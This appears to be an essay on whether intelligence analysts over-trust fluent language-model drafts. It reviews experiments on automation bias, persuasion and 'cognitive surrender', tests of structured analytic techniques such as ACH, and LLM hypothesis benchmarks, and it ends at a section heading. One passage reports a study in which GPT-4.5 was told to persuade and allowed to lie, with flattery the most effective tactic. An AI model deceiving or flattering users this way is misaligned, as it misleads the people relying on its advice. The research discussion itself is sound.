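Participants trusted an answer more when its wording was more confident and when its explanation was longer. The data were 25 times as probable if explanation length affected trust as if it didn't. This ratio measures the strength of the evidence for an effect, not its size. Longer explanations didn't help participants spot errors. Given one right and one wrong answer picked at random, participants would rate the right one as more likely to be correct 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with no explanation, compared with 50% for guessing.

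The models' internal probabilities were a better guide to which answers were right than their explanations were. Given one right and one wrong answer, the probabilities ranked the right one higher in 75% to 78% of pairs, while people who read the models' ordinary explanations did so in only 59% or 60%. Matching the wording of the explanations to the internal probability narrowed this gap.

These results are strong evidence that length raises confidence, but they don't isolate the effect of fluency. A longer explanation also contains more reasons, and it can be sensible to trust an answer that comes with reasons. The experiment also provides little evidence about checking, because the researchers told participants not to look up the trivia answers, and the models are several generations old. Still, the result is a reason not to take length as a sign of effort, since a model can expand a two-line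 judgement about State A into two pages without any more information about it.

Conversation seems to persuade people much more than a bare answer does. In one of four experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), 420 students answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and facts, then received advice on five of their answers. The last piece of advice always contradicted a correct answer, in which students were on average 95% confident. Of the students who saw only a message naming the wrong answer, 17% switched to it, compared with 42% of those who exchanged text messages with GPT-4.5 for up to five minutes.

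Fluent prose could explain part of that difference, but so could the model's reasons or its replies to objections. The labels also differed, since the hint came from "an experimental AI assistant" while the instructions for the conversations mentioned only "an advisor". Across the experiments, flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success. The researchers also told GPT-4.5 to be as persuasive as possible and allowed it to lie, so their figures probably overstate the influence of an ordinary assistant.

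### Accepting wrong answers

People also accept wrong answers from a model that isn't arguing with them. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) calls this "cognitive surrender", which means adopting a model's answer with minimal scrutiny. Shaw and Nave gave 359 people seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

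In this experiment, 121 participants worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. The researchers had secretly set it to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short explanation either way. People working alone solved 46% of the puzzles. Those with the chatbot solved 71% when it was set to be right and 32% when it was set to be wrong.

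When the chatbot was wrong, people who consulted it adopted its answer 80% of the time. That figure exaggerates its influence, because people tend to give those wrong answers anyway. The fall in correct answers from 46% to 32% is a better guide. Participants consulted the chatbot on only 53% of the puzzles where it was set to be wrong, so if the whole fall came from those consultations, each one lowered the chance of a correct answer by about 27 percentage points on average.

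In a study by Shaw and Nave, access to a chatbot raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65% to 77%, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Receiving more wrong answers did not clearly lower people's confidence. Shaw and Nave suggest that the chatbot's fluent, confident replies discouraged scrutiny. This is plausible, but the study could not test it because every reply was fluent and confident.

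Two further experiments tested whether time pressure, or payment combined with feedback, changed how often people followed a chatbot's wrong advice. A limit of 30 seconds per puzzle made people less accurate overall but did not clearly make them follow wrong advice more often (75% without the limit and 72% with it). In the other experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected the chatbot's wrong answers 42% of the time, compared with 20% for the other participants. Intelligence analysts have much stronger reasons to be accurate than these participants had, but they seldom learn so quickly whether they were right.

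AI advice may also discourage people from admitting ignorance. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that this happened even when the advice was wrong and participants had an incentive to be accurate. If State A's leader hasn't yet decided whether to attack, "we don't know" is the best answer an analyst can give.

### Learning when to distrust a model

Analysts who use the same model every day might learn how far to trust it. Jones and colleagues tested this with students by varying the advisor's track record. The advisor was always right, right half the time or always wrong on the first four questions, and the researchers then measured how often it changed a student's answer to a fifth. Only some students learned the correct answer after each question.

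| Advisor's record | Unsure students, with feedback | Unsure students, no feedback | Confident students, with feedback | Confident students, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% | 67% | 38% |
| Right half the time | 80% | 88% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% | 21% | 48% |

With feedback, the students learned to distrust a bad advisor, though it still persuaded most of those who were unsure. Without feedback, an advisor that was always wrong persuaded unsure students about as often as one that was always right. Among confident students the gap was 10 points, which could easily be chance. Trust also started high and fell only when the students saw errors, so a model can mislead analysts even before it has a record of being right.

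The advisor was at least as persuasive when it was wrong as when it was right. Among the unsure students who received feedback, it won agreement 76% of the time when arguing for a true answer and 82% of the time when arguing for a false one. It argued for each about equally often, so when it persuaded a student, it was right about 48% of the time (0.76 ÷ (0.76 + 0.82)). The students' average confidence rose from 21 to 76 on a 100-point scale, while their accuracy went from 51% to 47%.

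Knowledge offered some protection. The students' first conversation was about a question they had felt very sure of, and the advisor had no track record yet. When it disagreed with them, it persuaded them 84% of the time if its answer was true and 57% of the time if it was false. If true and false answers were equally common, an answer that persuaded them would be true about 60% of the time. An expert on State A's army should therefore judge a draft about that army better than a generalist would, but these students still accepted more than half of the false answers.

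### The machine label

Automation bias can occur even when a system produces no prose. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, warn that it can erode people's control over the systems they supervise. In 2003, errors in the American Patriot missile's automated tracking and identification system contributed to two accidents that killed three people. An organisational habit of relying on the automatic settings made the errors worse.

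In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested how labelling advice as a machine's rather than a human's affected the decisions of 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly or wholly obscured aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary. They then usually received a recommendation and could change their answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random, and was attributed to either "an AI algorithm" or a human analyst. Both kinds of adviser were described in the same words, either as extensively tested and trained or as still in testing and training.

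Participants changed their answers 23% of the time. They changed more often for the human adviser when the adviser was described as extensively tested, but more often for the algorithm when it was described as still in testing, so the machine label did not consistently raise or lower trust. The description of the testing raised the rate for the algorithm by only 1.7 points, about half the effect of making the aircraft harder to identify.

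People with no background in AI were slightly wary of the algorithm, people with a little relied on it most, and reliance levelled off among those with the most. In the fitted curve, the odds of changing an answer were about 1.3 times as high at the peak as among people with no background. In a later article, Horowitz (2026) suggests that automation bias may become less likely as people gain experience with AI. That may be true in the long run, but an agency that gives all its analysts a short introduction to AI could leave many of them near the peak of reliance.

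The experiment is large and uses a military task, but it measures reliance rather than automation bias, because changing to a correct answer counts the same as changing to a wrong one. Horowitz and Kahn argue that the public is a fair stand-in for the junior personnel who identify aircraft, but it is a much poorer one for analysts who have studied a foreign leader for ten years.

Jones and colleagues found that people agreed with a language model 83% of the time and with human advisers 65% of the time. But the advisers wrote their own arguments, so the model's arguments may simply have been better.

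### Distrust, and evidence from professionals

People sometimes trust machines too little. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues found that people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes often avoided it afterwards, even when it had outperformed a human forecaster. Professionals may be especially sceptical. In 2019 Jennifer Logg and colleagues found that national security professionals working for the US government gave less weight than lay people to an algorithm's advice when making forecasts, and their forecasts were less accurate as a result.

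That experiment comes closest to testing the right people, and its result is some evidence against automation bias. But the advice was a number, and an analyst who would ignore "12%" from an algorithm might be more receptive to a page that explains, in the agency's own vocabulary, why an attack is unlikely.

Specialists also reacted cautiously in a crisis exercise described in *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis* (Chivvis and Kavanagh, 2024). Chivvis and Kavanagh asked technology and regional experts to work through an imaginary Chinese blockade of Taiwan, and offered them a hypothetical AI assistant that could suggest military actions and explain the likely consequences. The experts immediately wanted to know more about the system, because they needed to understand its reasons before they could trust its recommendations. They also wanted to weigh the recommendations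 against the views of the people in the room. Chivvis and Kavanagh conclude that AI might slow decisions instead of speeding them up.

This is a useful counterexample, but weak evidence about fluent writing. The assistant was hypothetical, so nobody had to find the flaw in a persuasive draft, and people who gather to discuss AI are more likely than most to ask how it works. The participants also saw the opposite danger. One compared having an AI at the table to having Henry Kissinger there, and Chivvis and Kavanagh warn that an analyst might hesitate to challenge a system that colleagues consider all-knowing.

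Nicholas Clark, a retired US Army colonel and former special operations intelligence officer, argues in the counterterrorism journal CTC Sentinel (2025) that there is reason to worry. Clark relies on a study by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues in which people wrote essays with ChatGPT, with Google search or with no help. The ChatGPT users had the lowest brain engagement, performed worse, and copied and pasted more over successive essays.

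The study is at best weak evidence about analysts. It had only 54 participants, and we would expect lower brain activity in people who have handed over part of a task. Writing an essay also differs from reviewing one. Clark's argument about the loss of practice is more persuasive. Military planners learn by planning, even when events make the plan obsolete, and analysts probably learn by drafting in much the same way. Those who work through forty reports themselves find out where the evidence is thin, and they would need to know that to catch a mistake in a model's draft.

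None of these studies tested whether serving intelligence analysts would find a known error in a model's draft. An agency could run that test cheaply with old, declassified cases, and some may already have done so without publishing the results.

### Why intent is harder to check

Clark gives an example of a confident error that a reader can easily catch. Google's AI stated that "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy cat" contains every letter of the alphabet, which is true of the familiar version ending in "dog". Anyone can check the sentence against the alphabet and find that D and G are missing. Analysts have no similar list for checking a model's claim that State A's leader wants concessions and not a war.

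An analyst can still check that the cited reports exist, that the dates match and that the reports mention the field hospitals. But a draft can pass all of these checks and still draw the wrong conclusion, because the model's estimate of how likely field hospitals are during an exercise may be wrong. The analyst can only compare that estimate with a human one, and reading the draft may have changed the human estimate.

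Later events don't always reveal what an adversary intended. If State A withdraws its troops, it may have been exercising, bluffing, or planning an attack that a warning deterred. Jones and colleagues point out that people may never get feedback on political matters, and their experiments suggest that without feedback, people don't learn to distrust a bad adviser.

Suppose an analyst thinks a draft has a probability p of being right. Checking takes 1 unit of effort and catches an error half the time if there is one, and an error left in the draft does harm equivalent to 10 units of effort. Checking is worthwhile if (1 − p) × 0.5 × 10 is greater than 1, so p must be below 80%. If polished writing raises the analyst's estimate from 75% to 85%, skipping the check will seem reasonable, even though the draft is no more accurate.

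If the draft concerns intent and a check would catch an error only one time in ten, the expected benefit of checking is (1 − p) × 0.1 × 10. This cannot exceed 1, so checking isn't worthwhile however much the analyst doubts the draft. An error would have to do 50 units of harm to justify as much checking as before. A mistaken judgement about war may well do a country that much harm, but an analyst with a deadline this afternoon feels the effort of checking more directly than the harm.

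More effort doesn't guarantee better answers. In the multiple-choice experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, participants answered after reading the model's answer, and chose the same one 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. Most of them lacked specialist knowledge, so they had little basis for deciding when to disagree. An analyst assessing an unfamiliar country can have the same trouble, and telling that analyst to be more sceptical would lead to more disagreement with the model but not necessarily to better judgements.

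Careful checking also takes much of the time that a model is supposed to save. Robert Dover, a professor at the University of Hull, writes for Centrum Balticum that the analyst's role is shifting towards finding the machine's errors, which takes more skill in handling evidence. Dover does not expect models to save labour in the short to medium term. An agency that adopts them to produce more assessments with the same staff will therefore probably check each one less, even if its analysts are as sceptical as before.

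Justin Edmondson, a senior analyst at the US Office of Naval Intelligence, sees this pressure in digital systems generally. Edmondson's September 2026 essay, *Judgment Under Tempo*, argues that platforms which reward speed and legibility gradually make it harder for analysts to gain a deeper understanding or withhold judgement. The argument rests on professional experience, and Shaw and Nave's time limit did not clearly make people follow wrong advice more often. But the habits Edmondson describes form over years, and a 30-second limit can't reproduce them. The essay also notes that these pressures rarely show up as immediate errors. Most military build-ups are exercises, so analysts who approve every fluent draft predicting another exercise will usually be right, and may go years without a reason to check more carefully.

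## How well do structured analytic techniques work for human analysts?

Intelligence agencies teach analysts structured analytic techniques, which are written, step-by-step procedures meant to expose the assumptions and alternatives in an analysis. A 2004 US law, passed after the intelligence failures over the September 2001 attacks and Iraq's weapons, required these techniques in intelligence production, and Britain and other Western countries introduced similar reforms.

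Analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), the best-known structured analytic technique, seems to help analysts see which evidence matters, but experiments give little reason to think it makes their final judgements more accurate. Correcting and averaging analysts' probabilities has worked better, although the benefit is narrower than it first appears.

### The techniques and the errors they target

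A key assumptions check starts from the current judgement, for example that State A is only holding an exercise. The analysts list everything that judgement depends on, including unwritten assumptions such as "State A's leader thinks a war would be too expensive". They ask why they believe each assumption and what could make it false, then look for evidence on the weakest ones. The check is mainly meant to catch premature closure, but it can also catch mirror-imaging if a weak assumption concerns how the leader thinks.

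Devil's advocacy and Team A/Team B analysis are both meant to prevent premature closure, which is settling on an explanation too early. In devil's advocacy, a manager asks someone to review the evidence again and build the strongest case for an explanation other than the prevailing one. The analysts must then answer that case or change their judgement. Team A/Team B analysis suits an office whose analysts already disagree. Each team argues for its own explanation from the same evidence, the teams challenge each other, and outside reviewers decide which arguments withstood the challenges.

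Red hat analysis is meant to counter mirror-imaging by having analysts reason as the adversary would. They write down what State A's leader knows, wants and fears, and whom the leader listens to. They then describe in the first person what "I" would do next, and compare this with what they would do themselves. The result can only be as good as their knowledge of the leader, and the mock Kremlin that Kent described had the same weakness.

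A premortem targets plausible-story bias. Before publishing, the analysts imagine that a year has passed and their assessment has proved badly wrong. Each analyst privately writes down how that could have happened, then the group pools the reasons and revises the draft. The exercise gives them a vivid story in which State A attacks, which they can weigh against their vivid story in which it withdraws.

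Indicators of change help analysts test a judgement after they have issued it. For each explanation, the analysts list events they would expect to see if it were true, keep those that are much more probable under one explanation than under the others, and set dates for checking them. Analysts who wrote in advance that field hospitals would point to an attack will find it harder to decide later that the hospitals are part of a realistic exercise.

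### An ACH matrix for the border case

ACH targets premature closure and combines several of these ideas. In *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, Heuer recommends it for controversial questions where analysts want to leave an audit trail. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy*, describe its eight steps:

1. Identify all the possible hypotheses.
2. List the relevant evidence.
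3. Draw a matrix with hypotheses as columns and evidence as rows, and rate each pair from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent).
4. Remove evidence that does not help to tell the hypotheses apart.
5. Add up only the negative ratings for each hypothesis. The one with the least evidence against it ranks as the most likely.
6. Check whether the ranking would change if a few critical items meant something else.
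7. Report the conclusions.
8. List indicators to watch for.

In the border case, the troop movements fit all three explanations, so analysts give them the same rating under each and discard them at the fourth step. The field hospitals and blood supplies count heavily against an exercise and somewhat against a bluff. Suppose the analysts also learn that State A has not cancelled its soldiers' leave and that its leader still plans a trip abroad. Each of these has a probability of 0.50 if State A is exercising or bluffing and 0.40 if it is about to attack, so both count slightly against an attack.

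| | Exercise | Bluff | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troop movements | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Field hospitals and blood | −2 | −1 | 2 |
| **ACH score so far** | **−2** | **−1** | **0** |
| **Bayes' rule so far** | **30%** | **17%** | **54%** |
| Soldiers' leave not cancelled | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Leader's trip still planned | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| **Final ACH score** | **−2** | **−1** | **−2** |
| **Final result from Bayes' rule** | **37%** | **21%** | **42%** |

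Once the evidence about the hospitals is included, ACH and Bayes' rule both rank an attack as the most likely explanation. They differ on an exercise and a bluff because the ACH score leaves out the starting probabilities, which made an exercise three and a half times as likely as a bluff. Leaving them out can also change which explanation ranks first. If the starting probability of an attack had been 0.02 instead of 0.10, Bayes' rule would put an attack at 17% and an exercise at 53%, but the ACH score would still rank an attack first.

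The last two items show what happens when analysts count inconsistencies without properly weighing them. Together they should lower the probability of an attack only from 54% to 42%. In the matrix, two weak signs against an attack cancel out one strong sign against an exercise, and ACH favours a bluff, the least probable of the three. An analyst could avoid this by removing the weak signs at the fourth step, but Mandel and colleagues found almost no official guidance on how to judge whether an item is useful enough to keep.

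The ratings are also subjective. An analyst who rated the hospitals as highly inconsistent with a bluff too (−2) would end up with a three-way tie.

A matrix would reproduce Bayes' rule exactly if each cell held the logarithm of the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis, and an extra row held the logarithm of each hypothesis's starting probability. For the hospitals alone, the totals would be about −3.4 for an exercise, −3.9 for a bluff and −2.8 for an attack, which ranks the three correctly. But analysts would then have to estimate the probabilities, which they don't have to do with ACH's simple ratings.

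### Early tests of ACH

Heuer's chapter calls ACH a "proven process". A US government handbook describes it as highly effective when there is a lot of data to absorb, but Mandel and colleagues say the handbook cites no evidence for this.

*Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Cheikes, Brown and colleagues, 2004) describes an early experiment in which 24 employees of a research corporation received 60 pieces of evidence about the 1989 explosion on the battleship USS Iowa. The participants divided 100 points among three explanations: a mistake in loading the gun, a spark from friction, and a bomb planted by a suicidal gun captain. Half learned ACH and filled in a matrix as the evidence arrived in four batches. The others rated the evidence only at the end.

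The researchers measured bias as the correlation between people's confidence in an explanation and how favourably they rated the next batch of evidence for it. The correlation was 0.28 with ACH and 0.36 without, a difference that could easily be chance. Among the twelve participants with no experience as analysts, it was 0.19 with ACH and 0.77 without. Among the twelve who had worked in intelligence analysis, it was 0.30 with ACH and 0.18 without, a difference that could also be chance.

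Analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) reduced confirmation bias only among participants who were not analysts, and that result comes from comparing seven people with five. ACH also didn't clearly make participants more willing to abandon the hypothesis they first favoured. The experiment couldn't measure accuracy, because nobody has conclusively established why the gun exploded.

Other early results were mixed. Cheikes and colleagues mention a 1999 study in which ACH helped intelligence analysts find the correct answer to one problem but not to another. In 2019 the intelligence scholar Martha Whitesmith found that ACH reduced neither confirmation bias nor the effect of the order in which evidence arrived. Many studies of these effects have fewer than 50 participants, which Whitesmith argues doesn't by itself make them too weak. That is fair when the expected effect is large, but a group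 of twelve could easily miss a modest benefit.

Stephen Coulthart's 2017 review of twelve core techniques was more favourable. He judged that highly credible evidence showed ACH to be effective. Mandel and colleagues call that conclusion unwarranted because the studies were small, several lacked a suitable control group, and almost none measured how accurate people's judgements were.

### A test with fifty analysts

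Mandel and colleagues then ran a test that did measure accuracy. They randomly split 50 British intelligence analysts, who averaged 14 months in the job, into two equal groups. One group took a half-day course in ACH and then used it on a problem. The other worked on the problem however they liked and took the course afterwards.

The analysts had to judge which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. The tribes made up 5%, 20%, 30% and 45% of the population. For each tribe, they knew how common twelve characteristics were, such as speaking a certain language or being under 40, and they knew which of the twelve the man had. If the characteristics are independent within each tribe, Bayes' rule gives probabilities of 8% for the Acanda, 15% for the Bango, 46% for the Conda and 31% for the Dengo.

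*The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) later examined what the same analysts wrote while they worked. The last three rows of the table come from that study.

| | Used ACH | Used no set technique |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in each probability | 26 points | 21 points |
| Total of the four probabilities (should be 100%) | 177% | 154% |
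| Correlation between rated and actual usefulness of the evidence | 0.68 | 0.17 |
| Chose the most probable tribe | 36% | 33% |
| Took the tribes' population shares into account | 12% | 52% |
| Checked how far the conclusion depended on particular items | 60% | 4% |

The analysts who used ACH were much better at recognising useful evidence, but their answers were no better. Their probabilities were slightly less accurate than the other group's, though that difference may be due to chance. Neither group did well. Answers picked at random would have been wrong by an average of 33 points, and an analyst who guessed a tribe would have been right a quarter of the time.

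One likely reason is that ACH gives no instruction to use starting probabilities, which in this task came from the tribes' sizes. An analyst who weighed all twelve characteristics perfectly but ignored the tribes' sizes would conclude that the man was most likely an Acanda, with a probability of 36%, when the correct figure is 8%. Only three of the 25 analysts who used ACH took account of the tribes' sizes, compared with 13 of the others. An intelligence analyst would make the same mistake by forgetting that most military build-ups are exercises.

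The study tested ACH as trained analysts use it, not as Heuer designed it. Five of the 25 analysts followed the rule of counting only the evidence against each hypothesis. Nineteen also counted the evidence in favour, which is arguably more sensible. In the other group, 16 analysts drew a matrix without being told to. Both habits made the groups more alike, so the study could have missed an effect of following ACH faithfully.

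Defenders of ACH can also object that real intelligence problems are messier than this scenario, which supplied exact percentages and included a truth serum to rule out lying. Mandel and colleagues reply that they see no reason why a technique that fails on an easy problem should succeed on a harder one.

That reply is only partly convincing, because the instructions made the problem easier by naming all four tribes, so nobody could overlook the right answer. ACH might help most when analysts could overlook it, and this experiment couldn't test that. Israel's analysts in 1973, for example, might have done better if they had been made to write "attack" at the head of a column and rate every report against it.

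### Trading one bias for another, and adding noise

In 2018 Welton Chang, Elissabeth Berdini, David Mandel and Philip Tetlock argued more generally that, because many biases have an opposite, a technique designed to reduce one can push people into the other. Trainers warn analysts about overconfidence, for example, but the analysts whose forecasts Mandel and Barnes studied were underconfident.

Suppose analysts say 70% for events that happen 80% of the time. If a course on overconfidence persuades them to say 60% instead, the gap doubles from 10 to 20 percentage points, and the part of their Brier score that comes from poor calibration rises from 0.01 to 0.04. In strategic warning, analysts trained to distrust their first explanation could begin to mistake military exercises for preparations for an attack.

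Chang and colleagues' other objection is that breaking a judgement into steps gives analysts more chances to be inconsistent, which adds noise, or random variation in how people judge the same material. The problem about the tribes needed 48 separate ratings, and Dhami and colleagues found that only one of the 25 analysts using ACH applied the rating scale consistently. Mandel and colleagues construct a case in which three analysts agree about all the evidence but rank two hypotheses in three different ways, because each interprets "highly inconsistent" differently.

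Random errors partly cancel when analysts add up many ratings, so more steps don't always mean more error. But the ACH scale is so coarse that a single point can decide the ranking, as it did in the border matrix. In the experiment, 80% of the analysts using ACH ended with at least two tribes tied, compared with 19% of those in the other group whose rankings the researchers could check.

Official descriptions of ACH differ. Dhami and colleagues note that analysts following a British defence handbook score how likely the evidence would be under each hypothesis and add up all the scores. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, describe counting the data consistent with each hypothesis, whereas Heuer's rule is to count the data against it. Two analysts who both report using ACH may therefore have followed quite different procedures.

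### The case for showing the reasoning

Supporters say the techniques shouldn't be judged by accuracy. Gustafson, in *Structured intelligence analysis for the modern military*, argues that they are "thinking tools" whose main value is to make reasoning clear and open to review. A commander who can see the assumptions, gaps and rejected alternatives can judge how far to rely on an assessment. An agency can also check the record afterwards to find where the reasoning went wrong, which is hard to do with an experienced analyst's hunch.

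This is a good argument, and the experiment with British analysts gives it some support. ACH left a record detailed enough for Dhami and colleagues to find that nine of the 25 analysts drew conclusions that didn't match their own matrices. A supervisor could have found the same thing and asked why. In the other group, the researchers could make this comparison for only 16 analysts, all of whom were consistent.

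But the same finding weakens the claim that the matrix shows how an analyst reached a conclusion. More than a third of the analysts using ACH must have relied on something outside their final matrix to reach their answer. A commander who read only one of those matrices would have misunderstood the basis of the assessment, and might have trusted it more because it looked rigorous.

Gustafson also says that structured techniques reduce the risk of catastrophic misjudgement, even if they improve accuracy only modestly. This is still a claim about accuracy in the cases that matter most, so it needs evidence. Gustafson suggests that using structure rigorously may explain why American and British analysts predicted Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 when French and German analysts did not. But these countries also differed in the intelligence they had and in how they remembered Iraq. Gustafson's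 2025 research with the British government reportedly found that structured reasoning and structured communication together made intelligence more reliable and useful. This is weak evidence so far, because the article doesn't describe the sample or how the research measured reliability.

Heuer doubted that experiments could show whether ACH works. In a 2010 online discussion, he wrote that he would be inclined to ignore any test that didn't exactly replicate how agencies use the technique, and to rely on common sense instead. Hardly any affordable experiment could meet that standard.

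### How much analysts use the techniques

Heuer and Randolph Pherson say that their manual, excerpted in Sheen's (2021) *Notes on Structured Analytic Techniques for Intelligence Analysis*, outlines procedures for evaluating and validating the techniques. US agencies had done little of this when Artner, Girven and Bruce (2017) studied the matter for the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* reports that none of the agencies routinely measured how often analysts used the techniques or what effect this had.

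Of the 29 CIA assessments in their pilot study, 23 showed no sign of a structured technique. Analysts may use a technique and leave it out of the finished document, but then the reader gets none of the transparency that Gustafson values. Some of the absence is probably due to analysts' own reluctance to use the techniques. Dhami and colleagues cite a 2007 study in which army intelligence officers resisted using ACH even after training and repeated instructions.

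There is less evidence about the other techniques. In their survey of earlier research, Artner and colleagues warn that formal devil's advocacy can backfire by making people more confident in the view they already preferred, and that authentic dissent works better. A group that has heard and dismissed an official critic may feel that it has done its duty. In a 2008 experiment, nine groups of three students used a shared version of ACH, and confirmation bias was stronger in the groups whose members started with similar beliefs. An agency may therefore gain more from a team whose members really disagree than from improving the forms they fill in. None of these trials tested red hat analysis, although it is the technique aimed most directly at mirror-imaging.

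### Correcting and averaging probabilities

The simplest improvement Mandel and colleagues found was to correct the analysts' arithmetic afterwards. The analysts gave the four tribes probabilities that added up to far more than 100%, although the man had to belong to exactly one. People often do this when they judge several possibilities separately, because each one seems fairly plausible while they are thinking about it.

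Suppose an analyst on the border case assigns probabilities of 50% to an exercise, 40% to a bluff and 60% to an attack, a total of 150%. Dividing each figure by 1.5 gives 33%, 27% and 40%. Mandel and colleagues mainly used another method, which finds the set of probabilities that adds up to 100% and is closest to the analyst's own. In this case, it subtracts about 17 points from each figure, giving 33%, 23% and 43%.

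This correction cut the average error on the tribes from 23 points to 15, and dividing by the total cut it to 13. The correction was more helpful for the analysts who had used ACH, because their totals were further from 100%. Afterwards, the groups were almost equally accurate.

A correction that reduces the average error can still make the most important estimate worse. Given the troop movements and the hospitals, the right probabilities in the border case are about 30%, 17% and 54%, where the last is the probability of an attack. Dividing the analyst's estimates by 1.5 cuts their average error from about 17 points to 9, but it lowers the estimate of an attack from a nearly correct 60% to 40%, which is much too low.

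Averaging the corrected answers of all 50 analysts brought the error down to 9 points, a total reduction of 61%. Most of the benefit came from averaging the answers of two or three people. An agency could do this easily by asking three analysts for separate estimates before they talk to one another.

The 61% reduction in error is less impressive than it sounds. Mandel and colleagues found that averaging random numbers reduced the error by a similar amount, because random numbers average out to about the same figure for every tribe. Ignoring all the evidence and answering 25% for each tribe would have given an error of only about 14 points. Repeating the tribes' population shares would have given an error of less than 10 points, nearly matching the combined judgement of 50 trained analysts. This may partly be luck, since the study had only one problem with one set of right answers.

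There is better evidence that the average contained some real knowledge. Averaging more analysts' answers steadily improved the accuracy of the tribes' ranking, whereas averaging random numbers did not.

Combining forecasts may help outside the laboratory too. Mandel (2019) doubts that it explains the apparent success of the US intelligence agencies' prediction market, but still recommends that agencies look closely at such methods.

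Training people in probability can help too. *Developing expert political judgment* (2016) reports that a lesson of less than an hour improved Brier scores by 6% to 11% in tests over four years of geopolitical forecasting tournaments, so a score of 0.200 would fall to between 0.178 and 0.188. Dhami and colleagues also point to research on confirmation bias in the general population. In a 1984 study, people became less inclined to dismiss conflicting evidence when they imagined how they would have reacted if it had pointed the other way. In a 2015 study, a single session with a video game that gave players feedback on their own biases still had an effect at least two months later.

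An analyst could apply the 1984 method to the field hospitals by asking, "If State A had sent no hospitals, would I have called that proof of an exercise?" If the answer is yes, the analyst can't reasonably treat the hospitals' presence as irrelevant.

Correcting and averaging only adjust numbers that analysts have already chosen, so they give no probability to an attack that nobody listed as a possibility. Averaging reduces errors that differ from one analyst to another, but not errors they all share. In 1962 Kent's analysts all believed that Soviet leaders would avoid a risk as large as putting missiles in Cuba, so an average of their estimates would probably have been just as wrong.

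## Which techniques help when a language model writes the assessment?

Structured techniques can be used with a language model in three ways. The model can apply a technique to its own draft, the analyst can apply one to the model's draft, or the model can use one to challenge the analyst's draft. A model that leans towards "exercise" will probably still do so when it reviews its own draft, whereas an analyst may have information the model lacks. A model's criticism of an analyst's draft can be useful even if its own assessments are poor, because it only has to raise something the analyst missed.

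No published trial seems to have tested any of these techniques on real assessments of intent. The closest is *LLM Augmentations to support Analytical Reasoning over Multiple Documents* (Yousuf, Defelice and colleagues, 2024), which tested models on three sets of fictional field reports from intelligence training. Each set hides a plot among irrelevant reports. With a plain prompt, the models mostly summarised. The researchers then added a memory that linked each new report to the lines of investigation it might belong to. With this memory, the score for picking out the relevant reports in one set of 41 was 0.81 out of 1, compared with 0.65 for simple clustering software. But the models' accounts of the plot remained superficial. The models included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so current ones may do much better.

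### Techniques the model applies to itself

*Before the Action* (Zhong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of techniques from intelligence work. Its benchmark, HypoArena, has 988 cases based on documents such as accident reports, company filings and research papers. The researchers removed each document's conclusions, left the facts, and asked 15 models to propose hypotheses. Each model answered directly in one condition and could choose from 12 techniques in the other, including analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), devil's advocacy, red hat analysis, a premortem and an assumptions check. Another model compared the answers in pairs, and the researchers converted its judgments into ratings like those used in chess.

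With the techniques, nine models improved and six got worse. Kimi K2.5, the weakest model, gained the most (88 points), and its share of wins rose from 12% to 21%. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the strongest, lost the most (58 points), and its share of wins fell from 72% to 57%. The average change across all 15 models was almost zero.

That average hides a difference between subjects, which appears when the published ratings are compared one subject at a time.

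| Subject | Models that improved with the techniques | Average change in rating |
|---|---|---|
| Accident investigation | 12 of 15 | +38 |
| Financial analysis | 11 of 15 | +24 |
| IT failures | 10 of 15 | +13 |
| Machine learning | 5 of 15 | −17 |
| Social science | 4 of 15 | −25 |
| Biomedical science | 2 of 15 | −34 |

The models could submit several hypotheses in the first three subjects but only one in the other three. Techniques that widen the range of explanations may help when models can submit several hypotheses and hurt when they can submit only one, although the subjects also differ in other respects. Assessing intent is more like investigating an accident than planning a biology experiment, so these results are mildly encouraging. But none of the cases was military or diplomatic, and unlike an accident, an adversary may try to deceive whoever is assessing its intent.

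The models chose their own techniques, so the results can't show which ones helped. More seriously, the judge rated how well grounded, insightful and useful the hypotheses seemed, not whether they were true. In anonymous pairwise comparisons, three models' direct answers beat hypotheses drawn from the original documents. When the same judge scored each answer separately, the hypotheses from the original documents came first. Human experts ranked the models much as the judge did in the three subjects where the researchers checked, but they too were judging quality. A technique that made hypotheses more persuasive but no more accurate would probably score better on this test.

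Zhong and colleagues also noticed that some models explored several explanations in their notes but left most of them out of the final answer. In the border case, a model's notes could include an attack while its draft mentioned only an exercise. People may be less prone to such omissions. In a RAND pilot study, Artner and colleagues found that intelligence publications using structured techniques generally covered a broader range of outcomes than other publications. An agency could require every hypothesis in a model's notes to appear in its draft with a probability.

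### Prompts that make a model look for the opposite

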